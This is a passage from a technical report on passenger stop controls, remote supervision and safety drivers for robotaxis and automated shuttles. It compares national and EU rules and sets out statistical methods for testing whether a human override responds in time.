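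| Zoox: Emergency Call Button above the seats | Support staff answer and can have the vehicle pull over or call the emergency services | The earliest safe place | Connecting the call, explaining the problem, finding a place |
| Cybercab: "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app, or the Stop button on the ceiling | The car pulls over, and support staff may contact the rider | The side of the road | Finding a place, especially on a highway |
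| Cybercab: door lever, pulled all the way up | The door opens and the trip ends | In the lane, or possibly at the side of the road if the car is going fast | Slowing down safely |

None of the three companies gives a time in seconds. If the conversation with Zoox's support staff takes 10 seconds, a vehicle at 25 mph travels about 110 metres before it starts looking for a place to stop. That delay is acceptable if a passenger feels sick or wants to get out early, but it is too long if the vehicle is about to hit a cyclist.

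Tesla's Stop button, located between the ceiling lights, could mislead passengers because it looks like an emergency stop. Pressing it makes the car pull over, so the car keeps driving until it reaches the side of the road. A passenger who presses it because of a pedestrian ahead has no reason to expect the car to keep moving.

The quickest way to stop a Cybercab is to pull the door lever. Tesla says to use it only in imminent danger, or if the car keeps going after a request to pull over, and warns that ending a trip improperly can cause serious injury or death. The passenger has to release the door while the car is moving, and the window may break. A light pull does nothing during the ride, which helps prevent accidental stops. But a frightened passenger is unlikely to remember how far to pull the lever, or to know that on a highway the same pull may send the car to the side of the road.

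The companies have good reasons not to give passengers an instant stop. A passenger has no training, may be drunk or playing a prank, and usually isn't watching the traffic behind. In Gothenburg, a sudden stop helped cause a collision even with a trained driver on board. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* notes that passengers with direct command of a Waymo could order it to do something illegal. A Waymo still has a steering wheel, but the ride stops if a passenger touches it or sits in the driver's seat, according to PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber*.

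Stopping is not always safe for the passenger either, as the harassment Jalopnik describes shows. If people outside are threatening a rider, pulling over leaves the rider next to them. Waymo's riders can change the destination instead, which may be better if the car can still move. But Jalopnik notes that dispatchers can't send police to a moving vehicle, so the rider may have to stop somewhere before help can arrive.

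Passengers can lose on-screen controls if the screen freezes. The Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH* (2026) describes a trip in Dallas during which the display froze on a message telling the passenger to exit safely. The passenger could no longer use the display to change anything, and an on-screen request to pull over probably would not have worked. A physical button or a phone app gives the passenger another way to make that request.

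On the same trip, the car missed an exit and joined a highway where traffic was moving at 80 to 90 mph. It then slowed to look for somewhere to pull over. Support staff called, but the call broke off within seconds. The passenger was unharmed but had no good option, since stopping in the lane would have been more dangerous than staying in the car.

### How a vehicle stops by itself

Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025) describes much of how a driverless Model Y reaches a minimal risk condition. In general, the process has five steps:

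1. The vehicle detects a fault, a lost connection, a collision or weather it cannot handle.
2. It chooses a place to stop that it can still reach.
3. It keeps steering, braking and tracking the traffic on the way there.
4. It stops, turns on its hazard lights and contacts support staff.
5. It stays where it is until somebody has checked that it may move.

After a fault in its hardware or connection, a Tesla robotaxi flashes its hazard lights at about twice the normal speed and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. After a collision it should stop and park, unlock the doors and open a voice connection to support staff. It cannot drive itself again until a Tesla employee has reviewed the incident, much as a machine cannot restart until someone releases its latched emergency stop button.

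The third step requires equipment that still works after a part fails. Zoox's robotaxi has two batteries and backup systems for steering and braking, so it can pull over if one of them fails, according to EVMagz. Engineers call this design fail-operational. A fail-safe design may shut down instead, which can leave the vehicle in the middle of the road. The Autopian's *The First Responder’s Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* criticizes Level 2 cars for doing roughly this after a fault, when they turn on the hazard lights and slow to a stop in a traffic lane.

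Pulling over has its own risks. In one of Tesla's 17 crashes, a car with a newly flat tire was pulling over when the tire hit a curb at about 17 mph. Stopping in the lane might have avoided the curb but left the car in traffic. The damage was minor, and pulling over was probably the right choice.

A lost data link is one of the easier faults to detect, and most of the companies that wrote to Senator Markey say their vehicles would stop safely if it happened. His office objects that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without remote advice. The objection has some force, since a car that has asked for help because roadworks block its way may have nowhere to pull over. If the link then fails, the car may have to wait in the lane. It will usually have stopped already, which makes a serious crash less likely, but it can block an ambulance.

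A stopped vehicle is harder to move if it has no steering wheel. Staff can drive a stranded Waymo away by hand. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, told Fortune (2024) that a stuck Zoox needs a tow truck if remote assistance fails, though she called such cases very rare. Tesla's employees apparently move the Cybercab at charging stations with a virtual joystick on its touchscreen. A passenger found the joystick still on the display, according to EVwire's *Here is the virtual joystick on Cybercab's screen* (2026). Buttons on a flat screen are adequate for leaving a parking space at walking pace, but they are a poor way to drive in traffic because the user has to look at them.

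### Split-second hazards and slower ones

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had got out of a car in a queue and quickly crossed the road from between that car and a large SUV ahead of it, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked before hitting the child, who had minor injuries.

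A remote operator could not have done better than the car did. At 17 mph, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 1.1 seconds. With Waymo's typical network delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction and a fast human response of one second, a remote command would arrive after 1.3 seconds, when the car had already stopped. This assumes that the operator was already watching, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* says that its remote operators do not monitor cars continuously. An employee on board with a stop button would have avoided the network delay, but could hardly have reacted sooner than the car.

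The remote operator was useful afterwards. The NTSB reports that the operator, who was in Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. These tasks could wait a few seconds, and they required a person who could explain the situation to a dispatcher and decide where the car should go.

In a driverless service, the driving system has to handle everything that happens within a second or two, including its own breakdowns. Waymo openly accepts this and told the senator that its requests for remote help are not meant for avoiding collisions.

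When the driving system fails without signaling a fault, the only person who might notice is a passenger. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* tells riders to tap "Pull Over" if the car keeps moving after a collision, and Zoox asks its riders to call support if they think the vehicle has hit something. A passenger can keep the car from dragging a damaged wheel or an injured person any further, but nobody on board had a control that could have prevented the collision.

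## What do laws and standards require?

California did not require the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica to carry anyone who could brake. The state would have required a safety driver at the wheel if Waymo had been testing an early prototype on the same street. Other countries also have different rules for trials and approved services. Depending on the country, an operator may need a person on board, someone who can intervene remotely, a stop control for passengers, or a vehicle that reaches a minimal risk condition by itself.

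The oldest of these requirements is Article 8 of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds Norway, Germany and the UK and requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. In 2016 the UN forum responsible for the treaty accepted trials in which a person inside or outside the vehicle was ready and able to take control. Since July 2022, Article 34 bis has treated the driver requirement as met while a driving system that complies with national rules is in use. Each country can therefore decide whether to still require a human.

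### Norway's testing law

The Forus shuttle had to carry an employee as a condition of its licence. Norway's law on testing self-driving vehicles, in force since January 2018, does not itself require anyone to be on board. The text that parliament passed, Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 1 (2017–2018)* (2017), covers both vehicles with no responsible driver and vehicles whose responsible driver is not in the driving seat (§ 2). A permit can exempt a trial from the ordinary traffic rules (§ 3) and set conditions (§ 5), such as an attendant or a safety driver. The authority could therefore drop the safety driver in Stavanger in 2026 without a new law.

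The act divides responsibility between three parties:

- The permit holder, usually a company, must take all necessary measures to prevent harm (§ 4).
- A named individual must make sure that the trial follows the rules and the permit, and must look after safety in particular when there is no responsible driver (§ 6).
- The responsible driver is whoever sits in the driving seat, unless the permit makes an exception. A person elsewhere has this role if the permit assigns it (§ 17).

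Under § 17, anyone who influences the driving while the vehicle drives itself also counts as the responsible driver. This clearly includes an attendant who steers with a joystick. It is less clear whether it includes someone who presses a stop button or approves a lane change from a control centre. If approval counts, the staff who reportedly authorise the Stavanger bus to overtake become its responsible drivers each time they do so. The permit should settle this in advance, because an employee who fears being blamed for a bad stop may hesitate to press the button.

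Operators must meet requirements under § 11 of the accompanying regulation. *Veiledning til søker*, the guidance for applicants from Statens vegvesen (the Norwegian Public Roads Administration), calls for proof that each operator has a driving licence for that type of vehicle, enough training, and knowledge of how the driving system works, but not for any evidence about response time. However, the trial must be at least as safe as traffic would be without the self-driving vehicle, and the administration can require an independent third-party review of the risk assessment. It could use these powers to ask how quickly an operator responds, if the trial's safety depends on it.

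Connected Automated Driving's *Norway*, a summary of the rules as of July 2024, says Norway required a safety driver "only under defined circumstances" and allowed remote operation with nobody in or near the vehicle. Stavanger's approval in 2026 therefore used an existing option.

Norway has not replaced the law. Solberg's *Etter åtte år med testing* (2026) reports that the administration had granted 121 testing permits between 2018 and May 2026. Every permit is temporary, which suits a trial better than a permanent bus service. The administration's proposal for a national strategy, *Forslag til nasjonal strategi for automatisert veitransport* (Statens vegvesen, 2024), concluded that the rules would have to change before Norway could put the technology into ordinary use. Statens vegvesen's *Informasjon om høring* (2024) explained that even a vehicle approved under the EU's technical rules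 would still need a Norwegian testing permit for the time being.

### A person on board

California has one of the clearest requirements for a human in the vehicle, but it applies only to the first stage of testing. Section 38750 of its Vehicle Code requires the test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be able to take over immediately. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed testing without a driver since April 2018, under a separate permit. It adopted its most significant rule changes since then on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

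In California, a manufacturer must now test with a safety driver and then without one before applying for commercial deployment. Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing, or 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Some of the new rules applied immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

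A mileage requirement gives engineers time to find faults, but it is a weak test of the safety driver. Google's own simulations indicated that its drivers prevented about one collision every 33,000 miles in 2014 and 2015. At that rate, a company would expect 1.5 such events in 50,000 miles and would have about a 22 percent chance of seeing none. It could therefore finish the phase without knowing whether its safety drivers would have acted in time.

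The new rules also let public bodies and universities operate self-driving transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds (6.35 tonnes). A small shuttle would meet that limit, but the Stavanger bus almost certainly would not. Its 52 passengers would weigh about 3.6 tonnes at 70 kg each, leaving less than 3 tonnes for the bus itself, which is electric and more than eight metres long.

Britain has a looser rule for trials. The government's code of practice on trialling automated vehicles expects a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The code is guidance, but breaking the underlying traffic laws is an offence. Section 1i of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires constant supervision during tests. If the vehicle is designed to drive without a driver, the supervisor must be on site, but the act does not specify a seat.

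Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af færdselsloven* (2025), a Danish bill that became law the same year, lets the transport minister ease the independent safety assessment of a trial when a safety driver is on board. This makes sense if the driver catches most of the system's mistakes. But after the Tempe crash, an authority that eases the assessment of the driving system should ask for more evidence about the driver.

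### A person who can intervene from elsewhere

Germany was among the first countries to require a remote human for regular driverless service. Sections 1d to 1l of its Road Traffic Act, in force since July 2021, allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas if they have "technical supervision", a person who can deactivate the driving system during a trip and approve manoeuvres it proposes (§ 1d).

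The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle all the time. Section 1e requires a vehicle that can manage without constant supervision, and § 1f lists what the supervisor has to do:

- assess and approve a manoeuvre when the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule
- deactivate the driving system without delay when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- evaluate the vehicle's reports about its own condition
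- contact the passengers and secure the scene after the vehicle has put itself in a minimal risk condition

Nearly all of these duties begin with a signal from the vehicle, so technical supervision offers little protection when the vehicle fails without sending one. It mainly covers recovery and passenger care. The act also protects against bad decisions by the supervisor by requiring the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and to refuse it and stop safely if it would endanger anyone. American robotaxi companies use the same safeguard for remote advice, and it has the same weakness in cases like the school bus.

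France also regulates the people who intervene remotely. They need a driving licence for the category of vehicle and an authorisation, according to DGITM (2024), the transport directorate of the French ecology ministry. A decree of August 2022 separates the operator who intervenes from the supervisor who checks that operators follow the procedures. This separation makes poor work easier to detect, though usually after the intervention.

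Slovakia's rules took effect on 1 December 2026. A remote supervisor must be over 18, have at least three years of driving experience, complete the manufacturer's training and work from a control centre in Slovakia. Refresher's *Taxík bez šoféra už čoskoro aj na slovenských cestách* reports that the supervisor may watch several cars at once but drive only one. No vehicle has yet received permission to operate.

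California's 2026 rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Companies must also give emergency services access to a manual override and a two-way link that somebody answers within 30 seconds, according to Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*. If local emergency officials order an area cleared, the company must direct its vehicles to leave within two minutes.

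The 30-second limit is one of the few response times set by law, but it applies to recovering stopped vehicles. It helps a firefighter who needs a stationary robotaxi moved, but not someone who sees one heading for a pedestrian.

### A stop control for passengers

German and EU law both give passengers a way to stop the vehicle. Under § 1e of the German act, the technical supervisor or the occupants must be able to deactivate the driving system at any time, and the vehicle must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires a means for occupants to request a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a safe stop (Annex II, section 6).

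Legally, the passenger's stop button sends a request that the driving system carries out, as do most passenger controls in American robotaxis. For the button to work when the computer has frozen, a regulator would also have to require separate wiring to the brakes.

### A vehicle that stops by itself

The EU regulation deals mainly with what the vehicle can do without help. Article 3 makes approval of the driving system depend on the requirements in Annex II, which cover normal traffic, critical situations, the limits of the operating conditions, failures (section 4) and the minimal risk manoeuvre (section 5). A manufacturer may choose to include a remote operator in its safety concept, in which case further requirements apply.

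The regulation remains in force, and the European Commission lists 24 March 2026 as the date of the current consolidated version. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made the latest changes. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The Commission now considers it appropriate to lift this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at very low speed, and has added safety requirements for such parking in a new Annex V. The limit still applies to buses and robotaxis.

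Sweden's transport agency expects self-driving vehicles to be approved in unlimited numbers in 2027. National rules will still matter then, because EU approval covers the vehicle, while each country decides where and how it may operate. The agency has commissioned advice on Sweden's rules from Lundahl, Andersson and colleagues, published in *Inriktning för en svensk regelmodell för automatiserad körning*.

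On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and use a safety case to show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules also cover vehicles without a "fallback user" (a person expected to take over), according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer by the security software company AUTOCRYPT.

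The UN forum adopted two parallel texts because not all countries have joined the same agreement. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Japan and most of Europe. GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, lists cars, buses and trucks among the vehicles the regulation covers. Countries have six months to object to a new regulation of this kind, so No. 185 could not yet be in force in early December 2026. The second text is a global technical regulation, which other countries, such as the United States, may put into their own law.

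Many older UN vehicle rules assume that somebody is driving, so expert groups had submitted 92 proposals to amend 88 regulations by June 2026. They also concluded that urban shuttles may need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). These shuttles, which are the vehicles that most often carry an attendant with a stop button, therefore fit the new system least well.

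Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle that needs a safety driver is not self-driving, so a company cannot pass the act's main test by providing an alert one. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. The vehicle must be capable of driving safely and legally without that monitoring. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), define this as driving to an "acceptably safe standard" with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

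The act also requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", an organisation responsible for how the vehicle drives (section 6 of *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles* (2024)). Section 12 provides for licensed operators for trips where no one on board could take over.

Most of this is not yet in operation. Wright, Argo and Machin write in *UK government's call for evidence on automated vehicle regulation* that almost all of the act needs secondary legislation. The government launched a pilot scheme for passenger services in May 2026 and a consultation on the safety principles in June, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). Until the full system starts, companies outside the pilot scheme depend on the older traffic laws and the code of practice.

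### Vehicles without manual controls in the United States

US federal law regulates the vehicle, while the states decide who may operate it. The federal brake standard for cars, No. 135, has long required brakes operated by a foot control. Because this rule concerns equipment, a driverless Waymo meets it by having a brake pedal, even with no driver to press it. A vehicle built without pedals needs a change in the standard or an exemption.

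Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, has allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years under such an exemption, with additional oversight. NHTSA is also simplifying the application process, known as Part 555, and contributing $5 million to a three-year partnership to develop a national performance standard. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA sent a proposed rule on automated vehicles to the White House for review in May 2026.

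For now, federal law can require a car to have a brake pedal without requiring proof that its driving system brakes for a school bus. A performance standard would be more relevant to safety than a rule about pedals. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the administration is working on requirements for how self-driving vehicles behave on the road.

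Congress may also restrict what regulators can require. A bipartisan discussion draft, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would prevent them from requiring manual controls in vehicles that carry only goods and would override state rules, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026). The case for manual controls is weaker when there are no passengers to protect, but people outside a truck still need protection from it, and someone must be able to move it after a breakdown.

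### Which rules check that a person responds in time

The table compares the main rules. "Proof" means evidence that a person notices a problem and acts in time; a licence or training certificate does not count.

| Rules | Who must be able to intervene | Stop control for passengers? | Must the vehicle stop safely by itself? | Proof that a person responds in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, testing law | Whoever the permit names, if anyone | Only if the permit requires it | Only if the permit requires it | No |
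| Germany, regular service | A remote supervisor | Yes | Yes | No, only a duty to act without delay after a signal |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A remote operator, if the safety concept includes one | Yes | Yes | No fixed time |
| UK, trial code | A driver or operator, in or out of the vehicle | No | No | No |
| UK, 2024 act | A person on board, for some vehicles | Not in the act's main test | Yes | Partly, for takeover requests |
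| California, first stage of testing | A safety driver | No | No | No |
| California, driverless | Remote staff | Not in the main 2026 changes | Yes | Only for answering emergency services |

None of these rules requires a company to measure how quickly its safety drivers or attendants respond to a silent failure, meaning one that triggers no alert. California came close when companies reported reaction times for 2015 to 2017, but they measured those times from an alert.

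Rules for takeover requests also cover people who don't respond. Section 7 of the UK act requires that the person have enough time to take over and that the vehicle can deal safely with a person who doesn't. UN Regulation No. 157, for Level 3 cars, requires the car to keep checking that the driver is available, using signs such as eye movements or use of the controls. If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must stop by itself, but it must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins, unless there is a severe failure.

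Ten seconds is longer than most people need to respond, and the car stops itself if someone takes longer. An automatic stop would also help when an attendant is busy with a wheelchair, but only for failures that the vehicle can detect.

### What became of the recommendations after Tempe

In November 2019, after the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require anyone testing a driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, and that NHTSA check whether the plans included adequate monitoring of the operator's attention. It asked Arizona to require an application for testing, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the application before granting a permit. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.

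NHTSA kept the self-assessments voluntary. In 2020 it started a website where companies could voluntarily share information about their tests, and in 2021 it ordered them to report crashes. The order has been valuable, and it led to the publication of Tesla's 17 crash narratives. But companies report a crash after somebody may have been hurt, while the NTSB wanted NHTSA to find weak supervision before testing began. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a programme that would have included a review of companies' safety processes, but only for those that chose to join. The plans that Land Line lists for 2026 cover exemptions, guidance and the future performance standard.

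Under a 2021 Arizona law (section 28-9702 of the state's Revised Statutes), a company that runs vehicles without a human driver must submit a plan for dealing with the police and a statement that, among other things, the vehicle will reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails. The law lets a company test with a licensed driver without a comparable plan for keeping that driver attentive, even though inattention was the problem in Tempe.

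The association of state administrators can advise its members but cannot bind them. California already required a permit and a training programme for test drivers before the crash, which was part of what the NTSB wanted. The recommendations led to better information about crashes, but companies remained largely responsible for keeping test drivers attentive.

### Why regulators require a human, and why they stop

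Norway started with people on board because the technology was immature. Stortinget's *Innst. 32 L (2017–2018)* records that the parliamentary committee handling the law wanted testing to proceed gradually, in step with technical development. According to the administration's guidance, the small shuttles that towns were trying out could not read road markings, signs or traffic lights, or behave normally at junctions where they had to give way, so they stopped and needed manual help. The administration also advised towns to choose roads with little traffic and speed limits of at most 30 to 40 km/h.

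These reasons no longer apply when the vehicle can handle junctions and traffic lights by itself, as the Stavanger bus apparently can. A second reason for requiring a human is to protect against failures that nobody has foreseen, and this need is harder to eliminate. The British and UN rules at least require the manufacturer to address it by arguing that the whole system is safe. The strength of that argument depends on the evidence behind it and the authority that reviews it.

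Regulators also give economic reasons for removing the human. UN officials said that common rules prevent "fragmented national approaches" and give manufacturers clarity, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, spoke of removing unnecessary barriers to innovation. The Norwegian strategy mentions a shortage of professional drivers and better transport for people who cannot drive. These benefits are legitimate, but they are not evidence that a particular vehicle is safe without a person.

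The Norwegian strategy bases its safety argument on the assumption that driver error causes 90 percent of accidents that kill or seriously injure people. This doesn't mean that a driving system would prevent 90 percent of these accidents, because it would avoid some human errors, such as driving drunk, but make errors of its own, such as losing track of a pedestrian each time it reclassifies her. The strategy also calls it unrealistic to demand zero incidents, which is fair, since human drivers could not meet that standard either.

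## How can an operator show that an override is good enough?

No regulator in the comparison requires proof that a person responds to a silent failure in time, so an operator that relies on an override has to produce that evidence itself. The evidence must cover the vehicle and the person together, because someone who catches half of all failures may be adequate in a bus that fails once a year but not in one that fails every day.

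### One hazard at a time

The operator starts by listing what can go wrong. For each failure, the operator records how much time it leaves, what action would help, and how likely the person is to take it. The table does this for the Detroit shuttle, using failures that Zhong and colleagues describe and a hypothetical one, an undetected pedestrian. The times are rough calculations that assume the shuttle is travelling at its speed cap of 18 km/h and brakes at 2 metres per second squared.

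| Failure | Time for the attendant to act | Action that would help | What the chance of success depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shuttle loses its satellite positioning and brakes hard without warning | None | None once the braking starts | Nothing the attendant does |
| The shuttle plans a wrong path and swerves | About 0.3 seconds, if the lane edge is a metre away | Checking position and direction before switching to automated mode | Whether the attendant can see that positioning works |
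| The shuttle mistakes steam for an obstacle and brakes | Several seconds, if the attendant knows the spot | Driving manually past the steam | Knowledge of the route |
| The shuttle sets off towards an object in its blind spot, a metre away | About 2 seconds, with gentle acceleration | Pressing the stop button | Whether the attendant can see the ground in front |
| The shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian 20 metres ahead | About 2.7 seconds | Pressing the stop button | Attention, and how long the attendant waits for the shuttle to brake |

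When a vehicle loses positioning, the operator should assume that an override has zero chance of preventing harm and look for another remedy. An emergency stop in Detroit slightly injured a standing passenger who was holding on to a support ring. Seat belts or more reliable positioning would have helped, but not a more alert attendant.

The attendant can realistically prevent the swerve only by acting before it begins. To hand control back to the driving system, attendants had to bring the shuttle within three metres of its route and within 10 degrees of the right direction. The handover could still fail if the positioning was not working and the attendant had not noticed.

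The list must also include the frequency of each failure, which is often harder to get. The shuttle's manufacturer refused to disclose its operating data, so Zhong and colleagues had to rely on what the attendants observed. An operator should get access to this data before signing a contract.

The override can also fail. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) calls for a list of the subsystems that must be free of faults before a vehicle operates in a given mode. The stop button and the handheld controller belong on that list, so that a shuttle does not carry passengers in automated mode when either is broken.

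### The rescue formula

Koopman and Osyk treat the vehicle and its supervisor as one combined system. Its failures include those that the driving system makes and the supervisor does not catch:

remaining rate of dangerous events = failure rate × (1 − probability of rescue)

The probability of rescue is itself a product. The five links described earlier can be grouped into three, each measured only in cases where the previous ones held:

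probability of rescue = P(notices) × P(acts in time, having noticed) × P(the action works, having acted in time)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driving system has one dangerous failure per 10,000 km. The attendant notices 70 percent of these failures, acts in time in 90 percent of the cases they notice, and removes the danger in 95 percent of the cases where they act in time. The attendant then rescues the vehicle in about 60 percent of failures (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95), which leaves one unrescued failure per roughly 25,000 km.

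An operator can also use the formula to find which improvement would help most. If the attendant noticed 90 percent of failures instead of 70 percent, the distance between unrescued failures would rise to about 43,000 km. A stop button that always removed the danger would raise it only to 27,000 km.

An average rescue rate can hide the failures that matter, so the operator should apply the formula to each hazard and add up the results. Suppose that six out of ten failures leave plenty of time and the attendant rescues 90 percent of them, while the other four leave about a second and the attendant rescues 15 percent. The attendant rescues 60 percent overall, but fast failures account for 3.4 of the 4 that are not rescued. Training the attendant to handle slow failures perfectly would therefore prevent only 15 percent of the unrescued failures. Driving more slowly or fixing the fault would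 help much more.

### Why the links are not independent

Darkness, glare and heavy rain can blind the cameras and the attendant at once. An operator who tests attendants on an average trip will therefore overestimate how well they perform when the driving system fails.

For example, suppose a shuttle drives 20 percent of its distance at night but has 60 percent of its failures then. Its attendant rescues 80 percent of failures by day and 40 percent at night. Tests spread evenly over the distance would give a success rate of 72 percent, but the real rate is 56 percent because most failures happen at night. With one failure per 10,000 km, the operator would expect an unrescued failure about every 36,000 km but get one about every 23,000 km.

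People watch less closely when a system rarely fails. The next table, which again uses invented numbers, shows how this can cancel part or all of the gain from better automation.

| Dangerous failures of the driving system | Rescues that succeed | Unrescued failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 km | 60% | 1 per 25,000 km |
| 1 per 20,000 km | 60%, if attention holds | 1 per 50,000 km |
| 1 per 20,000 km | 20%, if attention collapses | 1 per 25,000 km |
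| 1 per 50,000 km | 60%, if attention holds | 1 per 125,000 km |
| 1 per 50,000 km | 30%, if attention halves | 1 per 71,000 km |

In the third row, halving the failure rate makes the public no safer. In the last row, a fivefold improvement in the driving system makes the road less than three times as safe.

Koopman and Osyk expect the greatest danger at an intermediate stage, when the vehicle fails too rarely to keep its supervisor alert but too often to be safe alone. They argue that a company should tighten supervision during this stage, even though the vehicle is improving. The company's safety argument can therefore become weaker after a successful year, and the company needs to measure supervisors' attention again whenever the failure rate changes a lot.

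### Measuring the links

Surprise faults on a closed track come closest to testing a whole rescue. An engineer makes the vehicle ignore a dummy or set off too early, and the attendant or safety driver does not know whether or when this will happen. AVSC (2019), a guide on test drivers from the industry's Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, recommends practising with artificial faults in initial and refresher training. It says companies should never evaluate drivers this way on public roads and suggests simulators for the riskiest situations.

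To find out how well an override handles silent failures, an operator must test it with a silent fault. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the automated car followed a path towards the side of a motorcycle, and only the driver could prevent the collision. But this happened in every automated trial, and the researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions. That design suits a study of how people intervene, but in a company's test it would produce overly favourable results because the staff would be expecting the fault.

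Visual Expert, a website on human factors, objects more broadly that sessions in such research are short and that people behave at their best when they know they are being tested. Most test drives should therefore end without a fault. At one surprise fault per four-hour shift, 300 tests take 1,200 hours, and faults would still be far more frequent than in a mature vehicle. Attendants should also have their usual seat, controls and duties during the test, including helping a passenger with a wheelchair.

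Gaze records show how often a person looks at the road. This sets an upper limit on how often they notice a failure, since people can look straight at a hazard without reacting. The figure for junctions and other places where failures are likely matters more than the average over a trip. *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023) describes a system that combines driver and vehicle data into an attention score, which can trigger warnings. AVSC sensibly adds that such a system should be mature technology, so that a company does not test an unproven monitor and an unproven vehicle at the same time.

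For the second link, the operator needs the whole distribution of response times. If a hazard leaves 2.7 seconds and 88 of the 100 people who noticed it acted within that time, the link's value is 0.88, whatever the average response time was. Anyone who noticed but never acted counts as a failure. The first link already accounts for people who never noticed, so counting them again here would make the override look worse than it is.

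On public roads, the evidence comes from real interventions. AVSC tells companies to document every unplanned intervention and its outcome, and to have a separate team review unusual cases. Reviewers can then simulate what would have happened if the person had not intervened, as Google did. They should also check random stretches of driving in which nobody intervened, because the vehicle and the driver can both overlook a dangerous situation that ends harmlessly by luck (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*).

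### How many tests are enough?

If an override fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below some limit, the operator needs enough successes to bring this chance down to 5 percent at the limit:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claim about the override | Successes needed, without a failure |
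|---|---|
| It fails less than once in 10 attempts | 29 |
| It fails less than once in 20 | 59 |
| It fails less than once in 100 | 299 |
| It fails less than once in 1,000 | 2,995 |

A single failure raises the requirement for the third claim from 299 tests to 473. The operator has to choose the number of tests in advance, because an operator that starts again after every failure will eventually get a run without failures, even with a poor override. A good override can also fail the test, since one that fails once in 1,000 attempts has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 299.

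Modest claims take far fewer tests to check. If attendants succeed in 60 of 100 tests, the true rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent, which is precise enough to use in the rescue formula. An operator needs several times as many tests to claim 99 percent in a safety case.

These figures assume that the tests are independent. Ten attendants who take 30 tests each do not provide 300 independent results, because an attendant who is slow once will probably be slow again. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, leaving the equivalent of 77 independent tests. Even if there are no failures, this supports only the claim that the override fails less than about 4 percent of the time. Testing many people a few times each is better. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022)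 develops a more rigorous way to draw cautious conclusions from such results.

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out that some of a vehicle's failures are neither random nor independent, so even a large number of tests can miss the unusual cases that matter most for safety. Tests of the person who has to stop the vehicle have the same limitation. For example, three hundred successful stops for a dummy in daylight are weak evidence that the person would stop the vehicle in time for a child at dusk.

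### What published methods ask for

Koopman and Osyk's safety argument for road testing has three main claims: that the supervisor is alert and responds in time, that the supervisor handles the failure adequately, and that the vehicle fails in ways a person can supervise. The last claim is the easiest to forget. A company can train excellent safety drivers and still be unable to make this argument if its vehicle tends to swerve with a third of a second's notice.

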